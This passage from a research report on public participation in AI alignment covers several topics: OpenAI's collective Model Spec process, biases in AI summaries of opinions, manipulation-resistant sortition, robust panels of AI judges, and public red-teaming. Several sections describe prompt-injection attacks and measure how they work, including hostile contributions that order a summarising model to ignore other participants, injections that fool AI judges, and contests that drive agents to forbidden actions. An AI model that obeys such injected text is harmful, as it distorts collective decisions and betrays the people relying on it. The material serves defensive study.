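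Participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices, without reading the Spec. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and it agreed with participants about 80% of the time. The model's earlier training on human preferences may have raised that figure. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

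OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they would bring the rankings closer together. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher realised that people would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method had missed.

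OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting others because of principle or feasibility. Reviewers considered product plans already under way, as well as risks that someone comparing four answers might not think about, such as large-scale political manipulation. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that guidance on political content was among the parts that changed, but this is thin evidence because the source is a short news item.

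This arrangement gives a hostile contributor little power. OpenAI chose the participants and the prompts, and it is less willing to accept changes proposed by the public to the rules with the highest authority. A paid panel may still include AI agents posing as people, but even if they distorted the results, staff could reject the proposals based on them.

The drawback is that participants have no authority over the outcome. In Coyne's terms, they provide evidence and do not act as a mini-legislature. OpenAI did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it concedes that a process with so many automated steps may not seem legitimate enough. OpenAI had also made some changes after earlier pilot studies with about 1,000 people. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that staff from several departments give final approval, and that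 public feedback is only one of the things they consider.

### Long and short lists of criteria

Participants in the 2025 study also wrote and rated criteria for a good answer, such as citing evidence or avoiding moral judgement. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned these into marking schemes for 986 prompts, after using language models to remove criteria that were unclear, irrelevant, self-contradictory or "excessively subjective". Removing criteria for being too subjective is risky in a study of people's values.

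About 15,000 criteria remained, or about 15 for each prompt. The full version of the dataset keeps all of them, even when they conflict. The core version keeps no more than four for each prompt, all highly rated and compatible with each other. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version contains a request for Islamic context and another to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, while the core version contains neither.

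Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views in the group. They later asked 982 people, including 685 from the original study, to rank new answers to some of the prompts. With either version, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, and the two versions put pairs of answers in the same order about 90% of the time. Shortening the lists made little difference on average, but these averages would barely change if the core version dropped a request that mattered only to a small group. This second round tested the marking schemes and did not ask people to approve changes to the Model Spec.

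The full version gives each criterion a weight of

$$\bar r\,n^{1/4},$$

where $\bar r$ is its average rating on a scale from −10 to 10 and $n$ is the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, its weight is 10. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, its weight is also 10, because participants did not rate each other's written criteria. This helps someone with a strong minority view, but it would help a saboteur just as much. Hitzig and colleagues present the scores mainly as a diagnostic tool and warn that developers who train models to maximise them could amplify harmful criteria.

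### Whose opinions a summary loses

A developer with thousands of comments may ask a language model to summarise them, but anyone who reads only the summary will miss whatever the model left out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) studied these omissions by collecting opinions from 3,000 Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and having 18 models summarise them. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and rated how well a summary represented them. The study trained a judge model on these ratings, then used it to score the summaries against individual opinions from 0 to 1.

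Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose to about 100, then stopped improving. The researchers collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two of the questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. The summaries were worse at representing the people who said yes. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives.

The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as a comment that tariffs were good for public discussion of race. The gaps for these opinions averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers divided people at random into groups of the same sizes, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result.

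The people who considered themselves a minority overlapped by less than 10% with those whose opinions the software classified as unusual. Some people who thought they were in the minority had expressed a common view, often hesitantly, while many who made an unusual argument did not think they were in the minority. A developer who tries to find overlooked opinions by asking people whether they are in the minority will therefore miss most of the unusual arguments.

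The gaps are small, and the judge model is imperfect. Its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. It may give low scores to vague opinions because they are hard to match with any summary. Some omissions are also harmless. For example, a policymaker doesn't need to know that one participant used AI for advice on brewing kombucha. But an unusual comment may be the only report of a serious harm.

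### Contributions that give orders to the model

A model summarising the contributions may also treat one as an instruction. An attacker can exploit this by writing instructions for the model into a contribution, which is called prompt injection. For example, a contributor might tell the model to ignore everyone else and announce a particular conclusion.

In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested such attacks using data from a 2023 UK experiment. Groups of about five people had written opinions on public policy, and a language model had drafted a statement of each group's shared view. Gudiño-Rosero replaced one opinion in each group with a hostile text and had seven fairly small models write new statements. The models included Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano and models from Google, Alibaba and Mistral. The analysis covered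 only cases in which the model had correctly reported the majority view before the attack.

When the hostile text supported a policy, 58% of statements that had opposed it changed to support it, as did 79% of ambiguous ones. When the text criticised a policy, 35% of supportive statements and 49% of ambiguous ones changed to opposition. Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals, invented authorities or false statistics. In nearly all the models, attacks that matched the positions of right-wing unionist parties worked better than those that matched the positions of left-wing parties that favour independence from the UK.

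Some of these changes could have happened without an injection. Replacing one opinion can change the result of an honest count when two people support a policy, two oppose it and one is unsure, but it cannot reverse a majority of four to one. In an ordinary vote, the attacker would control about a fifth of the total, but if a model follows instructions in the hostile text, the attacker can dictate the whole statement.

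Gudiño-Rosero then added defences to the Llama model one at a time. The table shows how often the attacks changed the position of the group's statement. When a defence removed the hostile text, the comparison used the majority among the remaining participants.

| Defence | Statements that changed position |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector deletes suspicious texts | 47.7% |
| The system also reduces each opinion to a position and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
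| The model also learns to count positions before it writes | 20.2% |

The detector caught more than 99% of the hostile texts and flagged no honest opinions, yet nearly half of the statements were still wrong. Much of the remaining error probably arose because the model could not count opinions reliably, which would explain why training it to count helped so much. Giving a calculator to a model without that training lowered the share of wrong statements to 29.6%.

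The full defence changed the position of about 15% of statements even when there was no attack, and reducing opinions to lists of reasons can remove the detail that makes an unusual view worth reading. The tests used a fixed set of attacks written in ordinary language. Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers can study a published detector and write texts to evade it. Larger models might respond differently.

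### Giving contributors a way to object

Organisers can separate contributions from instructions more completely by having people vote on each statement and ordinary software count the votes. A language model can then help with the wording without deciding what the group thinks. A hostile text could still spoil the wording but not change the count. Gudiño-Rosero's calculator test only partly follows this design, because software still had to infer each person's position from their text.

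Participants can also check the final text. In the UK experiment, they chose between draft statements, criticised them and then selected a final version. They preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Gudiño-Rosero attacked only the first draft, and so did not test whether participants would later reject a manipulated statement. They would probably notice if it contradicted what most of them had written. A missing minority concern is easier to overlook, and a majority may approve a statement without it. Organisers could ask each contributor whether the summary includes their view, then publish the answers separately for each position.

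Organisers could publish every removed statement with the reason for its removal, to make moderators accountable. In Collective Constitutional AI, the list would have had about 850 entries, many of them duplicates that could link to the statement that replaced them. The organisers would need to hide personal details and describe abusive statements instead of reprinting them, or trolls could use the list to spread abuse. Huang and colleagues released anonymised data, and OpenAI released its data and examples of proposals it had accepted and rejected. Neither group tested whether this openness led to better decisions or more public trust.

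There is even less evidence on appeals, since neither project describes a way for participants to challenge a removal. A few randomly chosen participants could hear appeals, seeing only the original statement and the reason for removing it. Limiting each verified person to one appeal would prevent an attacker from flooding them with complaints. Some people will not appeal because they expect to lose, so organisers should also review a random sample of removals. If 5% of the 850 removals were mistakes, a sample of 100 would contain about five of them. The organisers could restore those statements and check whether moderators had removed others for the same reason.

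## Choosing and combining the members of an oversight panel

A lottery can choose the members of an oversight panel that judges an AI system or writes its rules. A developer cannot fill such a panel with allies, because chance picks the members. But people must volunteer before the lottery can pick them, and organisers mostly have to rely on what volunteers say about themselves. Panels of experts or AI models avoid that problem, but a single interested party may influence who the members are, or the members may all share the same faults.

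### How a panel lottery works

Sortition usually has two stages. Organisers first invite a large random sample of the population, often thousands of people. Those who accept form a pool of volunteers and report their age, education and other characteristics. Software then draws the panel at random from the pool, subject to quotas on these characteristics.

*Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives example quotas for a 100-person panel in Wisconsin: 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, with 30 to 36 of the 100 holding a college degree. Organisers need quotas because some groups volunteer much more readily than others, and a plain lottery among the volunteers would reproduce that imbalance.

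Quotas also give people a reason to lie. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) shows this with numbers based on a real assembly. Organisers want ten people to discuss climate policy. A fifth of the population is less concerned about climate change, so the organisers reserve two seats for that group and eight for everyone else. One hundred people volunteer, but only four are less concerned.

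A concerned volunteer who answers honestly competes with 95 others for eight seats and has a chance of about 8%. If the same person claims to be less concerned, five people compete for two seats, and the chance rises to 40%. If four people told this lie, eight would compete for the two seats, and on average the liars would take one of them from the people the quota was meant to protect.

No selection rule can remove this incentive if it fills the quotas and treats people with the same answers alike. Organisers can reduce it by recruiting more volunteers. With ten times as many volunteers in the same proportions, answering honestly would give a 0.8% chance of selection, and lying 4.9%. They can also recruit more evenly. If 20 of the 100 volunteers had been less concerned, lying would have gained nothing.

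### Rules that reward one liar too much

When a panel has several quotas, many lotteries can satisfy them, and the software has to choose one. Two rules for choosing, leximin and the Nash rule, are meant to be fair to volunteers. Leximin, which many organisers use, first makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. The Nash rule maximises the product of everyone's chances.

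Flanigan and colleagues prove that both rules can fail badly when people lie. For any pool size, there are cases where one person can raise their chance of selection from zero to 100% by lying. A group of liars can take one seat each, up to just under half of the panel.

Their proof can be adapted to a ten-person panel on AI. Suppose the quotas require five people who use chatbots at work and five who do not, and also five who trust AI companies and five who do not. Of the 200 volunteers in the pool, 50 use chatbots and trust the companies, 50 do neither, and 100 use chatbots but distrust the companies. The five non-users must come from the 50 who do neither, so they also fill all five seats for people who distrust the companies. This leaves no seats for the 100 volunteers who use chatbots but distrust the companies.

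Suppose one of those 100 people falsely claims to trust the companies and not to use chatbots. The panel can include this person together with one of the other 99, because their answers balance in both quotas. Leximin raises the 99's chances of selection as far as possible, which requires selecting the liar more often, so it puts the liar on every panel.

The table shows what five rules would do in this example. The larger pool has the same mixture of people but only one liar, as in the smaller pool. An average volunteer's chance of being selected is 5% in the smaller pool and 0.5% in the larger one.

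| Rule | Liar's chance, pool of 200 | Liar's chance, pool of 2,000 | Lowest chance for anyone else, pool of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Nash | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Goldilocks | 50% | 16% | 0.5% |
| MaxEntropy | 54% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Minimax | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

Minimax makes the highest chance of selection as low as possible, so it gives liars the least to gain. Flanigan and colleagues prove that the gain under a rule of this kind shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the pool, which is the fastest rate any rule can achieve. But minimax does nothing to raise the lowest chances, and in all eight real pools they studied, it left at least one volunteer with no chance of selection.

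They also tested a liar with little information, who claims whichever answer to each question is least common in the pool. This strategy still defeated Leximin and Nash, even in large pools. Such a liar only needs to guess what kinds of people rarely volunteer, which is often easy.

### What Goldilocks and MaxEntropy give up

Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, designed Goldilocks to prevent chances from being either too high or too low. It chooses the lottery that minimises

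$$\frac{\text{highest chance}}{\text{average chance}}+\frac{\text{average chance}}{\text{lowest chance}}.$$

A volunteer with twice the average chance of selection adds as much to this total as one with half the average chance. If enough people share each combination of answers found in the pool, $c$ liars in a pool of $n$ can raise any one liar's chance by at most about $\sqrt{c}/n$, ignoring constant factors.

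This guarantee assumes that every volunteer would have some chance of selection if everyone were honest. The 100 distrustful chatbot users would have none, which is why Goldilocks does worse in the table than the guarantee might suggest. All nine real pools that Baharav and Flanigan studied met the assumption. In seven of them, Goldilocks brought both the lowest and the highest chance within 10% of the best that any rule could achieve. In the hardest pool, its lowest chance was 70% of Leximin's, and its highest was 1.38 times the minimum possible, compared with 3.5 times for Leximin.

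In four of the nine pools, however, the organisers could meet the quotas only by including a particular person on every panel. Changing the rule does not help in such cases, so the organisers have to relax a quota or find more volunteers.

*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes MaxEntropy, which gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of being chosen. An organiser could achieve this by drawing ten names at random until a draw meets the quotas, but that would take far too long with many quotas, so the software counts the valid panels instead. If Ana is on 3,000 of 10,000 valid panels, it selects her with a probability of 30%, then counts the panels that remain possible and moves on to the next person.

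De Azevedo and Gölz prove that MaxEntropy resists lying as well as any rule can as the pool grows, under conditions equivalent to those Flanigan and colleagues used. But it gives volunteers less equal chances of selection. Across 47 real lotteries, the least likely volunteer's chance averaged 3.4% under MaxEntropy, compared with 7.7% under Goldilocks and 8.0% under Leximin. The software failed to produce a panel within 20 minutes for eight of 86 lotteries, all eight of which had many quotas.

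In return, MaxEntropy produces more varied panels. The researchers removed one quota at a time, such as the one for age, and measured how often each rule's panels still met it by chance. The usual software for Leximin and Goldilocks chooses from only a small selection of the valid panels, and in many cases none of these met the removed quota. This matters for an AI oversight panel because organisers cannot set a quota for every community that a chatbot might affect.

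A variant called FairMaxEntropy lets organisers set each volunteer's chance of selection and makes the draw as random as those chances allow. Using Leximin's chances produces more varied panels, but a liar whom Leximin would always select is still selected every time.

Organisers, like volunteers, can cheat. To guard against this, some publish an anonymised list of about 1,000 possible panels and choose one with a lottery machine. Volunteers can count how many of the panels include them and work out their own chances. Baharav and Flanigan found that replacing the Goldilocks lottery with such a list barely changed anyone's chance. MaxEntropy needs a longer list. With 1,000 volunteers and 10,000 listed panels, de Azevedo and Gölz can guarantee only that each person's share of the list will probably be within 2.5 percentage points of their true chance, a wide margin if the average chance is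 3%. Nobody can tell from a public draw whether the volunteers told the truth or whether the organisers chose reasonable quotas.

### Characteristics that are hard to check

According to anecdotes Baharav and Flanigan collected from organisers, people who lie on these forms usually claim to belong to a marginalised group that is scarce in the pool. They choose characteristics that are hard to verify or awkward to challenge, and seem to act alone.

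Organisers who set quotas can check age, address and qualifications against documents. They can't verify opinions, and demanding proof of ethnicity, religion or disability may drive away the people the quota is for. An AI panel is likely to need quotas for attitudes to AI, because these probably affect who volunteers.

Flanigan and colleagues suggest dropping quotas for characteristics on which volunteers are especially unrepresentative. This removes the reward for lying, but it can do more harm than the lying would. In the climate example, a lottery without the quota would select an average of 0.4 people who were really less concerned. With the quota, it would select two if nobody lied and an average of 1.6 if one person did. Sixteen of the 96 concerned volunteers would have to lie before the average fell to 0.4. An organiser who expects only a few people to lie should therefore keep the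 quota and recruit a larger pool.

### Members who do not turn up

A panel can lose its balance between the draw and its first meeting, which may be months apart. Assos and colleagues examined 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found that young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out more often than others. They suggest that people with fewer resources find it harder to cope when childcare falls through or an employer changes a shift.

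Organisers usually keep alternates on standby, but choose them by rough methods, such as drawing a second panel in the same way as the first. Assos and colleagues use records of past assemblies to estimate how likely each member is to drop out. Their software simulates many possible sets of absences and picks the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. In tests with data from real assemblies, this method gave better representation with fewer alternates.

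The estimates will often be wrong, and a small error can lead to a very poor choice of alternates if the software checks only whether they restore every quota exactly. When the software instead adds up how far the panel is from each quota, the harm grows only in proportion to the error.

The method assumes that people drop out independently, which is reasonable when members do not know each other. It would be less reasonable if a campaign frightened many members of one community into staying away at once. The organisers would then need extra alternates from that community, and probably a way for its members to take part anonymously.

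### Experts and outside evaluators

Choosing members by lot suits questions of values, but a panel that has to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon needs members with rare skills. Many people with those skills probably have worked for a developer, compete with one or hope to get a job at one. The main threat is therefore capture, in which the developer under review or one of its rivals gains control of the verdict.

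A developer that chooses its own oversight panel can capture it without bribing anyone. Suppose 30 experts are qualified to serve and ten of them are lenient by temperament. The developer can fill a panel of seven with lenient experts, all of them honest. If a lottery picks the seven, the chance of a lenient majority is about 14%.

A badly designed independence rule can undo this protection. Suppose the developer may object to experts with a conflict of interest, and it uses the rule to remove ten of the 20 strict ones. The lottery then draws from ten lenient and ten strict experts, and the chance of a lenient majority rises to 50%. A rival could use the same rule to remove lenient experts. Someone with no stake in the verdict should therefore decide on objections and apply the same definition of a conflict to both sides.

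A strict definition of independence may leave too few people who understand the systems. The organiser could reserve a few seats for experts with declared ties, but even a few captured members make it easier for a developer to win a vote. On a seven-member panel that decides by majority, a developer that already has two votes needs to persuade only two of the other five members.

Members can also lose their independence after they join. An evaluator has a reason to soften a report if they depend on the developer for their next contract or if the developer can dismiss them. An organiser can reduce this pressure by paying evaluators from a fund that the developer does not control, fixing their terms in advance and allowing them to publish dissents. It can also draw the evaluators for each assignment by lot shortly before the work begins. De Azevedo and Gölz note that some political theorists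 value unpredictable lotteries because members are hard to bribe before anyone knows who they are.

### Panels of AI judges

Developers often use language models to score other models' answers, because human judgement is slow and expensive. A single judge may have a consistent bias, such as giving long answers higher scores, so some developers use several different models and average their scores. Research on this method, called a Panel of LLM Evaluators, found that a few small judges could match or beat one large one.

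*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) examines what happens when some of the judges fail. A judge may give nearly every answer top marks, score one quality sensibly and another absurdly, or produce output that the software cannot read and therefore records as zero. Across 13 judges, 0.6% of output was unreadable on one set of test questions and 3.4% on another. The smallest judge produced unreadable output on 33% of the second set. A hostile contributor who supplied one of the judges could cause any of these failures deliberately.

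If two judges give an answer 4 out of 5 and a third gives it 0, the average falls to 2.7. To limit the effect of such an outlier, Acharya and colleagues use a median instead. Each judge gives a list of marks, one for each quality, so they use the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the lists.

Taking the median of each quality separately is simpler, but it can hide serious faults. Suppose three judges mark an answer for accuracy, safety and clarity. The first gives 5, 5 and 0, the second 5, 0 and 5, and the third 0, 5 and 5. The separate medians are 5, 5 and 5, a perfect score, even though every judge gave the answer 0 for one quality. The geometric median is about 3.3 for each quality, because it treats each judge's marks as a whole.

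The method, called RoPoLL, is guaranteed to keep its error within a fixed limit whatever the faulty judges report, provided that fewer than half of the judges are faulty. Part of that limit is proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{d/N}$, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of an honest judge's errors, $d$ is the number of qualities and $N$ is the number of judges, so it shrinks as judges are added. Another part remains as long as some judges are faulty. This part is larger than the theoretical minimum by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, or about 2 for the four or five qualities used in these tests.

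With three judges, the method can withstand only one failure at a time. If each judge independently fails on 30% of answers, at least two will fail on about 22% of them, and the faulty judges can then determine the result.

The experiments used 13 openly available models with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters. The researchers replaced up to half of the scores with faulty ones. When a faulty judge gave each quality either the lowest or the highest mark at random, RoPoLL's error was about 19% lower than the average's. With 30% of scores replaced in this way, three judges with a combined 38 billion parameters were 1.31 times as accurate as the largest single model.

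RoPoLL's advantage was far greater, up to a thousandfold, when faulty judges could report numbers of any size. This result has little bearing on a well-run panel, because software can reject marks outside the scale and leave out unreadable output instead of recording it as zero. The 19% is therefore a better guide to the method's benefit. The ordinary average was the better choice when judges made only small random errors.

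### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding judges helps most when they make different mistakes. Many language models learned from similar text, so they often go wrong together. If $\gamma$ is the correlation between any two judges' errors, a panel of $N$ judges reduces random error only as much as this number of independent judges would:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\gamma}.$$

| Correlation between judges | Three judges | Thirteen judges | Any number of judges |
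|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 13 | No limit |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 | At most 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | At most 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | At most 1.4 |

Acharya and colleagues consider correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between judges typical. At a correlation of 0.5, increasing a panel from three judges to 13 adds the equivalent of less than half an independent vote, so they mostly used panels of three.

Correlation also undermines RoPoLL's guarantee, which holds only with a certain probability. For independent judges, the chance that it fails is at most $e^{-N\beta^2/2}$, where $\beta$ is a margin for more judges failing than expected and must be below a half. With three judges, this limit cannot fall below about 69%, so the guarantee is weak even when they are independent. For correlated judges, the limit becomes $1/(\beta^2N_{\text{eff}})$, which can be below 100% only if $N_{\text{eff}}$ is greater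 than 4. The researchers measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between their judges' failures, so $N_{\text{eff}}$ could not exceed about 2.2. The formula therefore gives no guarantee for panels like theirs, and the support for the method comes from the experiments.

A robust rule can even make shared mistakes worse. Suppose two judges from the same family of models miss a slur and give an answer full marks, while a third recognises it and gives a low mark for safety. The geometric median is exactly the marks of the two that agree, whereas the average would be lower. As with human raters, the rule provides no way to distinguish a faulty judge from the only one that noticed the problem.

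A prompt injection that fools one AI judge may also fool closely related models, so a single hostile text could win several votes. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing judges from different companies and measuring how often the judges make the same mistakes on answers that people have already checked. A slightly less accurate judge that makes different mistakes may improve the panel more than another copy of the best judge.

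Some systems let the judges read one another's opinions and debate before they decide. Acharya and colleagues note that their analysis does not cover these panels, because debate makes the judges depend on each other by design. They leave open whether such panels fail in the same way. A hostile judge could persuade the others as well as casting its own vote. Recording each judge's score before the debate would let a developer see whose opinions changed and investigate if they all moved towards one member.

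### Models that outsiders contribute

The same choice between relying on one member and combining several arises when outsiders contribute whole models to a shared system. Some systems route each question to the model that seems best suited to it, while others combine answers from several models.

Suppose a system has five models, and one of them is malicious and always gives the wrong answer. The other four are right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. If a router splits the questions evenly among the models, the malicious one answers a fifth of them, and the system is right 64% of the time. If all five models vote on every question, the majority is right about 82% of the time, compared with 94% if the fifth model were as good as the others.

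The difference is greater when the attacker targets one subject. A contributor could build a model that performs very well on chemistry tests but gives dangerous advice about one mixture. A router that relies on those tests would send it every chemistry question, and no other model would see its answers. In a vote, the malicious model would still have only one vote in five. These figures assume that the other models make independent mistakes, so a vote among closely related models would give less protection.

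Voting takes more compute, because every model has to answer every question, and it works best when answers are short enough to compare. For longer answers, a system can ask another model to merge the contributions into one text, but that model is then open to prompt injection. A system can use less compute by sending ordinary questions to one model and asking for a second opinion, from a model contributed by someone else, whenever a wrong answer could cause serious harm.

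## Opening red-team pools to outsiders

Red teaming differs from voting and judging because one good report can be enough to establish a failure. If a tester gets a chatbot to reveal a stranger's address and the developer can repeat the result, the failure is real no matter how many other testers missed it. Hostile testers cannot outvote the person who found it, but they can bury the report under false ones, keep their own discoveries secret, or use the test as cover for obtaining dangerous material.

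Suppose one person in 100 has the knowledge to find a particular flaw. A trusted team of 20 has an 18% chance of including such a person, while a pool of 464, the size of a public competition described below, has a 99% chance. If a tenth of the larger pool would keep the discovery to themselves, the chance of an honest report is still above 98%, but there is also a 37% chance that a hostile tester finds the flaw. A developer takes a smaller risk by opening tests of released models, because a hostile tester could have found the flaw anyway, whereas testing an unreleased model gives them an opportunity they would not otherwise have had.

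### What a wider pool adds

Mark Przybocki of NIST, the US standards agency, says in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal effects "not known ahead of time". In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested the more specific claim that it helps to match testers and raters to the social groups a model might harm.

In January 2024, 225 people attacked a language model in 8,360 conversations. Software generated each tester's instructions by combining up to five settings, such as the rule to break, how aggressive to be and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which group to target. Members of the target group carried out half of the hate speech and stereotype attacks, and outsiders carried out the rest. Two people then rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If their ratings differed by at least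 two points, a third person read both explanations and gave a verdict.

Members of a group were no better than outsiders at making the model attack that group, but they did rate the results differently. They judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (The combined figures are less reliable. The paper gives the outsiders' overall rate as 30% in one place and 39% in another, and neither fits with 41% for each rule.)

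Members of the group also objected more often to indirect references and to supposedly flattering stereotypes. Outsiders more often faulted the model for failing to challenge a user's offensive remark, and were more willing to excuse a conversation because the model had refused or added a disclaimer. A developer who recruits varied attackers but leaves the rating to its own staff may miss much of the benefit. The study has no independent standard for which ratings were right. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark targets have a stronger claim to judge it, a view close to Coyne's evidence model.

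Matching has practical limits. Participants reported their own gender and ethnicity, so a hostile tester could lie about them, as volunteers for a panel lottery can. The researchers also recruited fewer non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men than they wanted.

A varied group of people also does not guarantee a varied set of tests. Weidinger and colleagues used software to sort conversations into 20 subjects, comparing STAR with two earlier red-team exercises and with conversations that real users had flagged because a model behaved badly. Two subjects, "advice and recommendations" and "image analysis and software", accounted for 44% of the conversations flagged by users but less than 1% of the red-team conversations. Part of this gap arose because STAR's testers could not upload files, and differences in writing style may have affected the sorting. But people whose task is to attack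 a model tend to look for hatred, crime and secrets, so a developer who relies on them alone may learn little about bad advice.

### A national test open to any adult

In 2023, a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference drew 2,244 people, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. A year later, NIST went beyond conference visitors in a pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, recruited the testers through an online qualifying round open to any US resident aged 18 or over, and 457 people enrolled, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025).

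The testers tried to make a television guide reveal spoilers, a meal planner give harmful food advice, and a travel assistant state falsehoods. NIST (2025) explains that each task stands in for a more serious risk. Spoilers, for example, represent private or dangerous information that a system should withhold. This makes it safe to admit strangers, because the spoilers they extract aren't worth selling. But their success with spoilers may be a poor guide to whether they could extract information about weapons, since developers train models much harder to protect dangerous information than to protect spoilers.

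An application could also fail by withholding information it should have given, such as facts about an actor's other programmes. Testers therefore had a reason to report excessive caution as well as leaks. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire about how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, and whether they had seen harmful results outside the assigned task. NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers* list assessors as a separate role, so testers did not make the final judgement on whether they had succeeded.

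The pilot covered seven applications from five organisations, according to its report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. It had three parts: a fixed list of prompts, red teaming, and ordinary use by members of the public. Annotators examined 508 conversations across the three parts. Their first judgements included 185 that an application had broken its rules, 445 that it had not, and 111 that they could not tell. After NIST calibrated the judgements, 49 violations and 218 non-violations remained. The share of clear answers that reported a violation fell from 29% to 18%, which suggests how much a failure count can depend on the way an organiser handles disagreement.

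Those totals do not show what the red teamers contributed. NIST also published example risk scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | 0.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Television guide | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Meal planner | 6.3 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

Red teaming produced a higher score than the fixed prompts for two applications and a much lower one for the third. For the television guide, ordinary use produced the highest score. These examples support using several kinds of test, but they cannot show whether open enrolment helped, because no closed team attacked the same applications.

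The organisers then chose testers from the online round's 30 highest scorers for a harder test. These testers met at a cybersecurity conference in October 2024 and attacked systems that four companies or other owners had submitted. Selecting by score let the organisers admit people without asking for a degree or an employer's name, but it favoured people who were good at contests and could travel.

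The testers found 139 failures, including disclosures of personal data, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The full report never appeared. People familiar with the matter said officials had withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) treats public participation in tests and public oversight of their findings as two separate processes. In the in-person round, members of the public did the testing, but the wider public could not see what they had found or check whether anyone fixed it. Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom work for Humane Intelligence, argue that other countries can copy the approach. NIST has continued with it and lists a September 2026 planning manual for similar evaluations.

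### A competition with 464 entrants

Prize competitions attract far more attempts. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs public tests of AI security, counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes in a month-long contest with \$171,800 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later, smaller contest in which 464 entrants competed for \$40,000 by using prompt injection to try to make 13 models take forbidden actions. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times.

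The 50 most active entrants, 11% of the total, accounted for about 88% of attempts, submissions and successes. They averaged roughly 150 successes each, compared with 2.5 for the other 414. Open entry seems to have served mainly to find a few people with unusual skill or persistence. These totals don't measure how socially varied those people were. An organiser who had invited 50 known experts instead might have missed some of them, or might have got similar results at lower cost.

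Success counts can also exaggerate what the most active entrants found. The organisers removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario by comparing hashes, short codes calculated from each text, but changing one comma produces a different hash. One entrant supplied 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. All 63 are useful to a developer measuring how far a weakness spreads, but a developer paying for new discoveries would be getting closer to one than to 63.

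Software judged the submissions. One program checked whether the model had taken the forbidden action, and in most scenarios a language model also scored the visible reply against written criteria. Reviewers spending ten minutes on each submission would have needed more than 11,000 hours to do this by hand. The entrants also reduced the number of submissions to judge, because they saw each reply before deciding whether to submit it and held back three quarters of their attempts.

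However, software can check only for failures defined in advance. It can confirm that an agent sent a file to the wrong address, but it would miss an insulting description of a religious festival unless the organisers had thought to test for one. A contest built for efficient checking therefore loses one of the main benefits of inviting outsiders, who may recognise harms the developer has not considered. STAR paid people for their time, which gave them less reason to hurry or to concentrate on whatever failed most easily.

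The organisers gave the models different false names for each entrant, and the model each entrant saw first was effectively random. This made it harder for people to target a company they disliked or avoid one they thought was strong. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models. Entrants could still spend more effort on some models than others, so the success rates don't measure how often such attacks work in everyday use.

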